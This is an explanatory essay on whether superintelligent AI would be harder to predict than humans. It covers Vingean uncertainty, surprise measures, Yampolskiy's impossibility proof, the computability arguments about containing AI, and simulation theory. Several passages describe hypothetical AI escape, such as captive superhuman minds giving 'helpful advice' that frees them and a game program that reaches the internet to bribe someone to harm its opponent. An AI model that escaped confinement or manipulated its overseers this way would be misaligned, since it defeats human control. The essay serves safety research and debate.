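# Whether superintelligent AI would be harder to predict than people, and what follows for safety research

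## What the claim says and where it comes from

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly outperforms the best humans in practically all cognitive tasks. Since the 2000s, some writers on AI safety have argued that such a system would be harder to predict than a person. They say it would think of options that people overlook. They also say its mind would not resemble a human mind, so people could not predict its actions by imagining themselves in its place, as they do with each other. These writers conclude that specialists should work on its safety full-time, well before anyone builds it. Critics reply that a capable machine with a definite goal, whose insides engineers can inspect, could in important respects be easier to predict than a person.

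Part of this disagreement is about facts. Another part comes from the word "predict", which covers several different tasks.

### Four things to predict about an agent

An agent is anything that acts in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a company or a chess program. Action prediction means saying in advance which specific action an agent will take, such as which move it will make or which sentence it will write. Outcome prediction means saying in advance what the agent's actions will lead to, without knowing the actions.

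Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), then a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, illustrates the gap between these two tasks with the example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city he does not know. He cannot predict which way the friend will turn at each junction, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. He would be just as confident if the friend lived in another district and took a different route.

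The passenger's confidence depends on knowing what the driver is trying to do and trusting the driver's competence. If he didn't know the driver's goal, he couldn't predict the turns or the destination. Predicting an agent's goals is therefore a separate task, and the hard part is usually predicting the final goal, meaning what the agent pursues for its own sake. Yudkowsky calls skipping this task the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. A superintelligence could presumably bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but that doesn't mean it will, because nobody has shown that it would want to.

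An observer may also understand an agent's means better than its ends. The entry *Vingean uncertainty* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of a giant alien machine. An engineer who found superconducting cables in it could infer that its makers were highly intelligent and wanted to carry electricity efficiently, while having no idea what the electricity was for.

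The remaining target of prediction is the statistics of an agent's behaviour over many cases. A motor insurer does not know which customers will crash next year but can estimate fairly closely how many will. This kind of prediction needs a long record of comparable cases, which developers can build up for a language model that answers millions of questions. Yudkowsky points out that there is no such record for catastrophes caused by AI, so nobody can read a small annual probability off actuarial tables, as one can for asteroid strikes.

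### Calibration and surprise

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted things happen. If a forecaster gives rain a 25% chance on each of 100 days, and it rains on about 25 of them, the forecaster is well calibrated. Surprise is a measure for single events. In bits, it is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability *p* that the predictor gave to what then happened:

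surprise = −log₂ *p*

If a predictor gives an event a 25% chance and it happens, the event carries 2 bits of surprise, the same as correctly guessing two fair coin tosses. An event given a 50% chance carries 1 bit, and one the predictor thought certain carries none. The average over many events is the predictor's score, and lower is better.

An observer can be well calibrated without any insight into what they are predicting. Arbital gives the example of a chess position with 20 legal moves. Someone who gives each move 5% is well calibrated, since the player must make exactly one of the 20, but gets 4.3 bits of surprise every time. Now suppose a stronger observer can pick out a favourite that the player chooses half the time, and spreads the other 50% evenly over the remaining 19 moves. This observer gets 1 bit of surprise when the player chooses the favourite and 5.2 bits otherwise, or 3.1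 on average. The second observer is also well calibrated, but is less surprised on average because they know more about the player. The natural reading of "hard to predict" is that average surprise stays high even for a well-calibrated observer.

If an option nobody thought of was given zero probability, the formula makes the surprise infinite when it happens. A prudent predictor therefore reserves some probability for "none of the above". With 1% reserved, the surprise from an unlisted option is 6.6 bits. The score is then finite, but the predictor still doesn't know what the unlisted option will be, so nobody can prepare for it specifically.

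Good calibration may well matter more for safety than avoiding surprises. Yudkowsky writes that not knowing how to build a friendly AI is not deadly in itself, as long as the builders know they don't know. He fears the mistaken belief that a system will be friendly. People who expect to be surprised can wait or add safeguards, which confident people tend not to do.

### From an unwritten story to an argument about research

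The idea began as a problem in writing fiction. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, published the story "Bookworm, Run!" in *Analog* in March 1966 (Author Wars, *Bookworm, Run!*). In his 1987 collection *True Names... and Other Dangers*, which Arbital quotes, Vinge recalled that he never wrote the "important" sequel, about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. He had once tried to write something similar, but John Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge decided that every writer who imagines an intelligence greater than human faces the same problem. He added that when such intelligences exist, extrapolation will break down and the world will pass beyond human understanding.

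Campbell's objection is about actions. A writer whose character is cleverer than the writer has to supply that character's plans, inventions and conversation, and cannot. The writer can still correctly say that the character will win the war or make a fortune. Vinge's own conclusion is much stronger, because in a world beyond understanding nobody can foresee the outcomes either.

Vinge kept to the stronger version, at least in words, in his best-known essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He started from the mathematician I. J. Good's 1960s definition of an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across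 the future" at that point.

Vinge nevertheless made predictions about superhuman minds. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like a human one that runs much faster, from "strong superhumanity", which is more than a gain in speed. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast through a thousand years of a dog's life, would ever arrive at a human insight. He argued that nobody could safely confine even the weak kind, and asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that, over some years of their own time, the captives would come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set them free.

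The example, if one accepts it, successfully predicts something about a superhuman mind. The reader cannot say what the helpful advice would be but can say where it would lead, and so predicts the outcome without predicting the action. The reader does this by imagining what he or she would want in the prisoner's position. That is legitimate here only because the weakly superhuman prisoner is assumed to be a sped-up human. Vinge thought that strong superhumanity was the better guide to the future, and the method lacks this justification for a strongly superhuman mind.

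Arbital uses Vinge's name for a more modest claim. Vingean uncertainty means being less sure of a smarter agent's actions but more sure of the outcome it will reach. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. The entry rejects the view that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own. Anyone who cites Vinge for the claim that superintelligence is unpredictable therefore needs to say which version they mean.

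Yudkowsky was mainly responsible for the step from storytelling to safety research. His draft of August 2006 became the chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008), edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. He gave the second reason for expecting trouble there, that AI minds would be unlike human ones, and called the field of knowledge he thought was missing "Friendly AI". In 2012 he returned to the need for full-time "Friendly AI programmers", who would now be called safety specialists, in a public exchange with Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had criticised the Singularity Institute.

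### The argument in five steps

Neither Vinge nor Yudkowsky set the argument out as a numbered list. A fair reconstruction is this:

1. A more capable agent finds options that a less capable observer misses.
2. People predict one another by using their own minds as the model, and this method fails on minds unlike their own.
3. A superintelligence would be more capable than people and unlike them. So it would be harder to predict than people are.
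4. So intuition and ordinary testing will not keep it safe.
5. So specialists must work on the problem full-time, before anyone builds such a system.

We can explain in theory why a weaker player should expect to miss a stronger player's options (step 1), and we can measure how often this happens in chess and Go, because programs for these games already beat every human and leave a complete record of their moves. However, Arbital notes that in a domain that is simple and closed enough, people may already know the best play, so a superhuman player couldn't surprise them. Noughts and crosses is an example. Business, war and scientific research are less simple and closed than board games, so results from games may well understate how many options people miss there.

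Studies of people bear on step 2 because they can measure how well people predict one another's behaviour, and whether the method gets worse as the other mind gets stranger. Yudkowsky offers an evolutionary reason for thinking that the method works on humans. If a complex adaptation needs ten genes, and each is independently present in half the population, only one organism in 1,024 (2^10) has all ten. Selection cannot assemble an adaptation from genes that so rarely occur together, so complex adaptations must be nearly universal within a sexually reproducing species, and human brains must share a basic design. No such pressure makes AI systems resemble people or each other, and he suggests that two AI designs might differ more than a human differs from a petunia.

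He wrote this before large language models arrived, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing. How far that training makes a machine human-like in the ways that matter for prediction is an open question that experiments on language models can address directly.

Step 3 compares AI with people, so it needs a baseline for how well people predict each other. Evidence that an AI system surprises people does not show that it surprises them more than other people do. Yudkowsky says that querying one's own brain "works fine" for predicting other humans, but he gives no error rate, and people misjudge their colleagues, voters and spouses. The questions about AI and about people also have to be equally fine-grained. An even guess among four options leaves 2 bits of uncertainty and an even guess among 20 leaves 4.3, so an agent can look harder to predict just because the experimenter has divided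 its options more finely.

Predictability also depends on who is predicting. Yudkowsky borrows the term "mind projection fallacy" from the probability theorist E. T. Jaynes to name the error of treating one's own state of knowledge as a property of the thing. By that standard, an agent is unpredictable only relative to a predictor with particular information and tools. A developer who can look inside a program and rerun it a thousand times on the same input has more information than a stranger who talks to it, and nobody can rerun a person. So Step 3 could be true of actions and false of outcomes, or true for the public and false for the developer. The most useful evidence for this step comes from experiments that ask the same predictors the same questions about people and machines.

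Step 4 uses "testing" in the ordinary sense of running a system through a sample of situations and trusting that it will behave similarly in the rest. The testers have to think of the situations that matter. Experiments on language models can show whether behaviour in tests carries over to use, and incidents with deployed systems show what developers failed to foresee. Both kinds of evidence come from systems weaker than a superintelligence, and the evidence itself does not show whether the findings would extend to one.

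Step 4 also does not follow from step 3 alone. Engineers often vouch for things they cannot predict in detail. Yudkowsky himself observes that civil engineers do not need to know whether an arbitrary structure would carry 30-ton vehicles. They design one particular bridge that they can say will carry them, and they leave a safety margin. He complains that builders of AI may have no comparable understanding of their own product. That complaint is as much about the state of the science as about superintelligence.

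The last step is a practical recommendation, which measurements of surprise can neither establish nor refute. Yudkowsky supports it partly by citing the psychologist J. R. Hayes's "ten-year rule", the finding that nobody achieves outstanding performance in any field without at least ten years of effort. Mozart began composing symphonies as a small child but needed another 13 years to compose outstanding ones. Yudkowsky concludes that future Friendly AI researchers must start training full-time years before anyone urgently needs them.

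This reasoning would apply to any hard problem with a deadline, so step 5 could be true even if superintelligence is no harder to predict than people. Step 5 could also be false while step 3 is true, because researchers working years ahead might have no way to learn anything useful about systems that don't exist yet. The most direct evidence about step 5 is the record of what full-time safety researchers have managed to find out in advance.

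## Why a more intelligent agent's actions are hard to foresee in theory

The argument for unpredictability starts from the premise that a more capable agent finds options a weaker observer misses. A short proof shows something close to this for chess. Much of the theoretical writing is an attempt to extend that proof to AI in general, or to reach the same conclusion from the mathematics of computation.

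### Vinge's Principle

A club player cannot predict every move Deep Blue would make. If she could, she could choose the move she predicted in each position and play at least as well as Deep Blue, which no club player can do.

This limit is called Vinge's Principle. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies it only to domains too complicated for perfect play, and only to prediction "without machine aid". Programmers who write a superhuman chess program therefore cannot foresee its moves in their heads, but they still understand how it chooses them. Deep Blue's programmers knew that it searched through possible continuations for positions it rated highly, and that it rated winning above losing. An AI system that designs its own successor faces the same limit, because it has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do.

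The proof turns a good predictor into a good player by having her play the moves she predicts, but in chess this produces strong play only if her predictions are nearly perfect. Suppose the club player predicts nine in ten of Deep Blue's moves, with her misses falling at random. In a 40-move game, she would depart from Deep Blue's play four times on average, and she would match every move in only about 1.5% of games (0.9^40). One bad departure can lose the game, so she could predict 90% of Deep Blue's moves and still lose to opponents it would easily beat. Vinge's Principle rules out perfect prediction by a weaker player, but it allows very good prediction.

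A reader commenting on the Arbital entry questions the second qualification. People could in theory predict Deep Blue's exact moves by carrying out all its computations by hand, but this would take an unfeasible amount of time. The reader concludes that the principle holds for Deep Blue only if there is a time limit, which seems right.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

The observer in the earlier example gives each of 20 legal moves a 5% chance, and so gets 4.3 bits of surprise from every move. Arbital compares Deep Blue with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities the observer would give to Deep Blue's move in that position. The observer's forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both opponents. If every position offered 20 legal moves, 40 moves by either opponent would carry about 173 bits of surprise.

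The forecast of the result is another matter. Suppose the observer is 99% confident that Deep Blue will beat the amateur sitting opposite. If it wins, the surprise is 0.0145 bits, and if it fails to win, 6.64 bits. The average is

0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64 ≈ 0.08 bits

So the observer has 4.3 bits of uncertainty about a single move but less than a tenth of a bit about the outcome of the game, which is an example of Vingean uncertainty. If the amateur instead played RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random using these flat odds, the same observer would expect the amateur to win.

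When every move has the same 5% chance, no move is more unexpected than another. Suppose instead that the opponent knows some chess and gives a certain queen sacrifice a 2% chance. Deep Blue plays the move it rates highest, so she thinks there is a 2% chance that it will rate the sacrifice above every alternative. If Deep Blue plays it, she learns that it rated the sacrifice above the move she had thought best. Its ratings are better than hers, so she is probably in more trouble than she believed. RandomBlue would play the sacrifice in 2% of such positions regardless of its merits, so she learns nothing about the move's quality when RandomBlue plays it. She still thinks it 98% likely that Deep Blue would have chosen something else, and she has probably won a queen without giving up anything in return.

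One set of move probabilities can go with two opposite forecasts of the result only because observers have limited computing power. The probability of a whole game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, each taken given the moves before it, and the probability of a win is the sum of the probabilities of all the games that end in a win. The move probabilities in every position therefore determine the probability of the result, and a reasoner with unlimited computing power could calculate it. Real observers cannot do this sum. They know from Deep Blue's design and record that it wins, but they cannot convert that knowledge into odds on particular moves.

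In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky considers what it means in practice to believe that one chess player is better than another. He is too weak a player to tell Kasparov's level from that of an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G", and would guess the same moves for both. His belief that Kasparov is better affects only his odds on the final position, and anyone can test the belief against that position.

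Readers of the essay objected that this was unremarkable. One said that nobody can work out a pinball's path off the bumpers, but everybody knows it will end in the hole. Another replied that someone who knew the odds at each bumper could calculate where the ball would end up, but someone who knew the odds of each of Kasparov's moves could not calculate the result without also knowing that he is trying to win. A third gave the example of a thermostat set to 20°C. The room's temperature is predictable as long as the thermostat works, but when the heating will come on is not, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room.

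A system's actions can be unpredictable and its outcome predictable without the system having a superior mind. This is true of a thermostat, and of any system that keeps correcting towards a target in circumstances the observer cannot foresee. But an observer who knew the room temperature would know what the thermostat was about to do, whereas Deep Blue's opponent sees the whole board, knows the goal, and still cannot work out the move. That extra uncertainty comes from the gap in skill, and it is the part that should grow as machines improve.

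### Yampolskiy's proof by contradiction

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, presented the idea as a formal impossibility result. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, claims that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict which specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take, even if they know its final goals. His proof is short:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
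2. Then that person can make the same decisions, and so is as smart as the superintelligence.
3. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. This is a contradiction, so the supposition is false.

This is the chess argument with a superintelligence in Deep Blue's place. It has the same weakness about degree, and the weakness is greater here because "decisions" now covers everything the system does. A less intelligent person could, without contradiction, predict 95% of them and miss the 5% that took superior insight. Yampolskiy accepts that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible. He says the result marks a general limit on how well such efforts can do, but the proof doesn't establish where that limit lies, or whether the missed decisions would be the few that matter or just choices between equally harmless ways of doing a job.

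The argument that predicting a system requires being equally smart also fails for anyone who has a copy of it. A developer can run the copy on the same input and read off the decision, which takes no great intelligence. Yampolskiy could answer that the developer and her copy together are as capable as the superintelligence, so the theorem still holds for unaided people. That is true, but developers can use a copy. The obstacles they face are more practical. The copy needs the same inputs, some of which depend on events that have not happened yet. It has to finish before the original acts, and it has to reproduce any randomness in the original. The trial run also has to happen somewhere it can do no harm.

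The proof also applies when both agents are human. By the same reasoning, a novice cannot predict all of a chess grandmaster's decisions. Patients are in the same position with their surgeons, and clients with their lawyers. Like the airport passenger, they manage by knowing the expert's aim and trusting the expert's skill.

Equally skilled agents do not predict each other exactly either. Many chess positions have several moves of about the same value, and two grandmasters of the same strength will often choose differently. An exact forecast would also have to include the opponent's mistakes. Predicting Deep Blue perfectly would require knowing its blind spots as well as having its skill, which is more than playing at its level requires. People already fail to predict each other perfectly, so the proof gives no reason to think that a superintelligence's predictability differs from theirs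 in kind, and any difference has to be one of degree.

Yampolskiy suggests, as a simple heuristic, that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. He offers no measurements to support this, and taken literally the heuristic is wrong. When RandomBlue chooses among 20 moves with equal probability, it has no chess skill, yet it surprises a well-calibrated observer as much on average as any player could. A beginner's blunders can also baffle an expert. Researchers have to measure how surprise changes as the gap in skill widens, and they can do so using the records of chess and Go programs.

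Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility", though he thinks people can still aim for safer AI. His proof does not establish that impossibility. A chess program that picks every move from a list of legal moves will never play an illegal one, and a programmer can confirm this by checking the code that draws up the list, without being able to predict a single move. Many of the things people want from a safe system also concern what it will never do. It may be impossible to state and check such a property for a machine that acts in the open world, but showing this would require a separate argument.

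### The argument from better world models

The online essay *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* (2023) tries to give Yampolskiy's conclusion stronger support by examining what happens as intelligence rises step by step, rather than starting with a system already far beyond people. It uses the framework of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The agent's value function estimates the total reward it can expect from a given situation, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. In a complicated environment, the agent also does better with a model, an internal way of predicting how the environment will respond to its actions.

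The essay argues that an agent's action comes from its policy, the policy depends on the value function, and the value function depends on the agent's model and current state. A predictor has to get all of these right. A more intelligent agent has a better model, so the predictor has more to capture, and past some point the predictor's own model is too poor to capture it. The essay also argues by contradiction. If a less intelligent agent B could predict a more intelligent agent A, B's worse model would have to reproduce A's better one accurately.

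The essay argues that B is unlikely to get round this by running a simpler or faster algorithm than A, because the pressures that made A intelligent also favour speed and economy. It adds that artificial neural networks are already much faster than people.

The gradual version is an improvement because it applies to systems that will exist before superintelligence does. For instance, it is relevant to leading AI laboratories' plan to have future AI systems do much of the safety engineering just in time. The contradiction is less convincing. In the essay, a "worse model" means a worse model of the environment as a whole. B can have a worse model in that sense and still model A well, because A is only one part of B's environment. A man who knows no physics may be able to predict exactly what his wife, a physicist, will do when a journal rejects her paper, because he needs only the parts of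 her model of the world that affect what she does next.

One of the essay's own premises also suggests that more intelligent agents could be easier to predict. The premise is that agents will come under pressure to keep their models simple, and that the ideal model would be only as complex as the laws that govern the environment. Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing. If good models approach the true laws in their shortest form, then the complexity of those laws limits the complexity of what a predictor has to capture, though working out what the model implies may still take a great deal of computing. Agents with excellent models will also tend to agree about the facts. Competent astronomers, for example, give the same date for the next eclipse, whereas incompetent ones may make different mistakes. A better model can therefore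 make an agent easier to predict when the predictor knows the truth too. The argument that intelligence makes agents harder to predict is strongest where the agent knows something that the predictor does not.

The essay then recommends predicting the agent's goal instead of its actions, but argues that this will probably get harder too. Training may leave an agent with a proxy, a goal that resembles the intended one but omits part of what people value. The essay cites a result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that, under plausible assumptions, optimising such a proxy far enough makes things worse by the measure people care about. A more capable agent optimises further, so the same small mistake about its goal does more damage. The Deep Blue example makes predicting outcomes look easier than this because the rules of chess define exactly what counts as winning.

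### Strategies that people would not recognise

An agent that knows things its observers do not can surprise them more deeply than a chess program can. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if an observer cannot hold all of its possible strategies in mind. Whether an agent is uncontainable therefore depends on the observer and the domain. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the board but easily contained in the wider world, because the novice knows it won't reach out and knock over the pieces.

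In the strong form, the agent uses facts that the observer doesn't know, and the observer would not recognise the winning strategy even after seeing it. Yudkowsky imagines people of the 11th century trying to cool a house. They could follow a plan to bring in cold water from the river and run it over nearby surfaces, but they would not understand a sketch of an air conditioner, because they don't know the physics that makes it work.

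The two forms call for different precautions. When people merely fail to think of a strategy, they can often judge it once someone points it out, as with a clever chess combination. They could then require an AI system to submit its plans and refuse the dangerous ones. Under strong uncontainability, the reviewers could examine a harmful plan and see nothing wrong with it. They could still learn something by trying it, as the medieval household would by switching on the air conditioner, but only if they could survive a failed trial.

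How much uncontainability to expect depends on the domain. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls a problem rich if adding computing power keeps yielding better solutions, and treats human psychology as a rich domain. Noughts and crosses is not rich, because people can explore all of it. A problem is also not rich if no feasible search can find its one excellent solution and the other solutions are all about equally good. A superintelligence might do no better on such a problem than a person. Yudkowsky warns against relying too much on simple domains, however, because every computer that plays a simple game sits in a complicated world. The game's rules limit the program's options only if the program can't affect anything outside the game. His extreme example is a noughts-and-crosses program that turns its own transistors into a radio transmitter, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander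 $20,000 to punch the human player.

The main historical argument for expecting the strong form is that people in the 10th century could not have set bounds on what people in the 20th would be able to do, even though both had the same kind of brain. But because their brains were alike, the difference came from accumulated knowledge, much of it gained through experiments and instruments. A superintelligence would also have to acquire such knowledge before using it, and the comparison does not show how much it could acquire by thinking alone.

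However, people now know some domains well enough to rule some things out. Yampolskiy quotes Arbital's example that even an arbitrarily smart agent should be unable to turn lead into gold by ordinary chemistry. He also quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who replied to Vinge that people can rule out futures that would break the laws of physics. These exclusions refute the claim that nothing is foreseeable, but they are of limited use to someone guarding a laboratory, because many harmful plans break no law of physics.

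An agent can be uncontainable without being smarter than its observers. It may surprise its makers, even if it is less competent than they are overall, by searching a part of the space of options that people handle badly. Yudkowsky thinks most anecdotes about AI algorithms doing surprising things can be seen this way. If so, these anecdotes are poor evidence about how greater intelligence affects predictability.

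### What computability theory rules out

Another argument starts from the halting problem and does not depend on a gap in skill. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this to properties of what programs compute. He proved that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property. Rice's theorem applies even to simple-looking questions, such as whether a program accepts exactly one password.

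*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to harm. A perfect harm checker would take any program and input and determine whether running them will harm people. For any program T, we can write a new program that first runs T inside the computer, where it affects nobody, and then does something harmful. The new program harms people if and only if T halts, so the checker's answer would reveal whether T halts. A perfect harm checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no algorithm can do. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could simulate any program on any input, and conclude that no algorithm can guarantee its containment in all cases.

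The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge replied the following month in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). CSER's main objection is that Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers study particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. Researchers have even proved that an operating system meets its specification.

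The objection is correct. Every checker fails on some program, but that program may differ from one checker to the next. A checker may also return "cannot tell". If engineers run only programs that a reliable checker has proved safe, they will reject some safe programs but never run a harmful one because of a false proof. Rice's theorem does not rule out this approach.

The main disagreement is whether a useful superintelligence could be among the programs that a checker can show to be safe. Alfonseca and colleagues think it could not. Formal verification, the mathematical proof that software meets its specification, works for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those for scheduling trains, but a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty must take in the state of the world. CSER answers that designers could build a system that does not run arbitrary subroutines, because the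 problems people want solved are not arbitrary. Neither side proves its point. CSER's answer also assumes that engineers can build in the behaviour they want. According to *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI*, nobody can engineer the right goals into current AI systems, even if they know what those goals are. CSER accepts that complex programs may have unintended consequences, and regards this as a great potential source of risk. But this difficulty is practical and does not depend on Rice's theorem.

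Whatever its practical force, the theorem is not specific to superintelligence, because the assumption it makes about a superintelligent machine also holds for a person working with pencil and paper. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves quote Turing's remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber, under strict discipline, "is in effect a universal machine". CSER points out that people hardly call humans unpredictable in principle for this reason, since people's choices follow some logic. Alfonseca seems willing to extend the conclusion beyond superintelligence. Yuan (2021) reports that he thinks full control of human-level AI is also impossible, and that he asks whether anyone can control a human being in all circumstances.

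Some of the hardest programs to predict have no intelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues describe the busy beaver, a type of Turing machine, which is a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Among machines with a given number of internal states, the busy beaver writes the most symbols on a blank tape before it stops. The five-state busy beaver takes 47,176,870 steps. When they wrote, the record for six states was more than 10^36,534 steps, and researchers believed, but could not prove, that about 40 small machines would run forever. Alfonseca and colleagues reason that a superintelligence, with vastly more states, would be even harder to inspect. They may be right, but size is an unreliable guide to how hard a program is to inspect. Engineers can write a very long program so that others can check it, yet it took until 2024 for a collaboration called the Busy Beaver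 Challenge to determine whether the last of the five-state machines stop, and nobody has yet done so for some six-state machines.

They also concede that people act without proof of safety every day. For example, nobody has proved that opening a phone app will not set off a chain of events that ends in a nuclear war. They say that containment can at best achieve an error rate that is arbitrarily small but above zero. They doubt that people's confidence in phones carries over to superintelligence, but add that computability theory cannot settle the question.

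*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) disputes how widely the theorem applies, even in theory. Fox builds a separate formalism for traits such as being intelligent, contained or moral. He finds that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has such a trait, so deciding this is not necessarily logically impossible. He also uses computability theory to predict a limit on superintelligence. If, as contemporary physics suggests, no physical system can compute a function that a Turing machine cannot, a superintelligence may compute faster than anything before it but will never have a general solution to the halting problem. Like people, it could not build a perfect checker for all programs.

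### Irreducible in detail, predictable at large

Yampolskiy also appeals to the physicist Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is to run it or simulate every step. Wolfram's standard examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each black or white. At every step, each cell takes a new colour that depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can show eight patterns, and a rule assigns a new colour to each pattern, so there are 256 possible rules (2^8). One of them, Rule 110, can in principle carry out any computation that a computer can. No algorithm can therefore answer every question about its long-run behaviour, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem.

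The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, asked what happens when an observer wants only the large-scale pattern. They used a method called coarse-graining, in which they grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single cell, and looked for a new rule that governs the blocks. According to *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008), coarse-graining the starting row and then applying the new rule must give the same result as running the original automaton and then coarse-graining. Israeli and Goldenfeld found rules that meet this condition for automata in each of Wolfram's classes, including irreducible ones. They reduced Rule 110 to a much simpler, predictable system. The new rules predict the blocks exactly but leave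 out the small-scale detail.

In physics, too, an overall outcome can be predictable when its details are not. Each cubic metre of air in an office contains more than 10^25 molecules, and *Prediction* (2010) points out that the path of each one becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. We can still predict what a thermometer on the wall will read in a minute without knowing those paths.

A superintelligence could be predictable in some respects even if its computations had no short cut. The prediction "Deep Blue wins", for example, is a coarse-grained description that covers an enormous number of possible final positions. Yampolskiy himself cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, and expects much future safety work to consist of finding out which features of intelligent machines are predictable.

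The comparison with gases and automata has limits. Israeli and Goldenfeld show that some large-scale features of these systems are predictable, but these may not include the features people care about. The temperature of a room is predictable because the irregular motions of its molecules average out. An agent's actions need not average out, because the agent chooses them for their effects, and a single bank transfer or line of code may determine the outcome. Unlike a temperature forecast, a coarse-grained forecast about an agent therefore requires knowledge of the agent's goal and trust in its competence, both of which the airport passenger had.

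## How people predict people, and whether the method works on other minds

To predict an agent from its goals, an observer first has to work out what it wants and believes. People do this with each other all day, mostly without noticing, and psychologists call the ability mindreading. If you know that Steve wants a banana, and that he thinks the shop has some and his kitchen has none, you can predict that he is going to the shop when he leaves the house. Researchers disagree about how mindreading works. On one of the two main accounts, it should fail on a mind very different from a human one.

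### Simulation and theory

According to simulation theory, people use their own minds as working models of other minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of a chess player trying to guess her opponent's next move. She imagines having her opponent's beliefs and aims, decides what move she would make, and predicts that her opponent will make it. She doesn't need to know how minds work to do this, because she uses her own mind to work out the move.

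The rival account, theory-theory, holds that people have mostly unconscious knowledge about minds. It includes rules such as "someone who wants something and believes an action will get it will normally take that action". The philosophers Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compare the two accounts to two ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave in certain weather. An engineer can calculate the answer from aerodynamic theory, or build a model of the plane and see what it does.

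If people predict others by simulating them, they have to keep their own beliefs and preferences out of the simulation. That takes effort, so they should often mistake their own views for other people's. People do tend to assume, for instance, that others know what they know. Huntington's disease, which damages the brain's machinery for disgust, provides further evidence of simulation. Patients have trouble both feeling disgust and recognising it in faces, even though they still know what disgust is. But they can recognise it from other visual cues, which suggests that they have a second method. Most researchers now think that people use both simulation and theory, though the evidence does not show how much each contributes.

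The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that simulation is a way of using a theory. If he imagines being a suspension bridge in a high wind, what he imagines happening next depends on what he knows about physics. Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman, who defended simulation, replied that a person needs a theory to simulate a radically different system, such as a bridge, but can simulate a relevantly similar one, such as another person, by running the same process. This reply supports step 2 of the argument for unpredictability, because a superintelligence might be too different from us to simulate without a theory.

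Heal also limits simulation to reasoning. If she knows that you want sushi and believe you can order it from a certain restaurant, she can work out that you will call the restaurant. But to predict how a drug will affect you, she needs to know what the drug does. If she is right, simulation may not require having the same kind of brain. A machine that reasoned soundly from its beliefs and goals would take some of the same steps as a person, so someone who knew those beliefs and goals could follow part of its reasoning. They would still need another way to find out what the machine wanted.

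### Human minds among possible minds

Besides his genetic argument that human brains share a basic design, Yudkowsky explains why evolution would have favoured simulation. The only powerful intelligences our ancestors met were other humans, so an instinct for putting themselves in the other's place was reliable. He cites research that people in every known culture feel joy, sadness, disgust, anger, fear and surprise, and show them with the same facial expressions. We overlook how alike we are because we rarely meet anything else, so an anthropologist wouldn't think to report that a newly discovered tribe eats food and tells stories.

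He then asks the reader to picture a map of all possible minds. All humans fit into a tiny circle in one corner, inside a slightly larger circle that contains all biological life. The rest of the map is every other possible mind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) makes the same point by comparing two people, the political theorist Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem vastly different to us because we are used to judging people against other people. An observer who saw their brains side by side might be unable to tell which was whose.

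Bostrom thinks an AI's motives could be far less human-like than an alien's. The alien would presumably have evolved, so it might well care about food, injury or its offspring. If it belonged to a social species, it might also resent free-riders or worry about its reputation. An artificial mind need not care about any of these things for their own sake, and its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on a beach.

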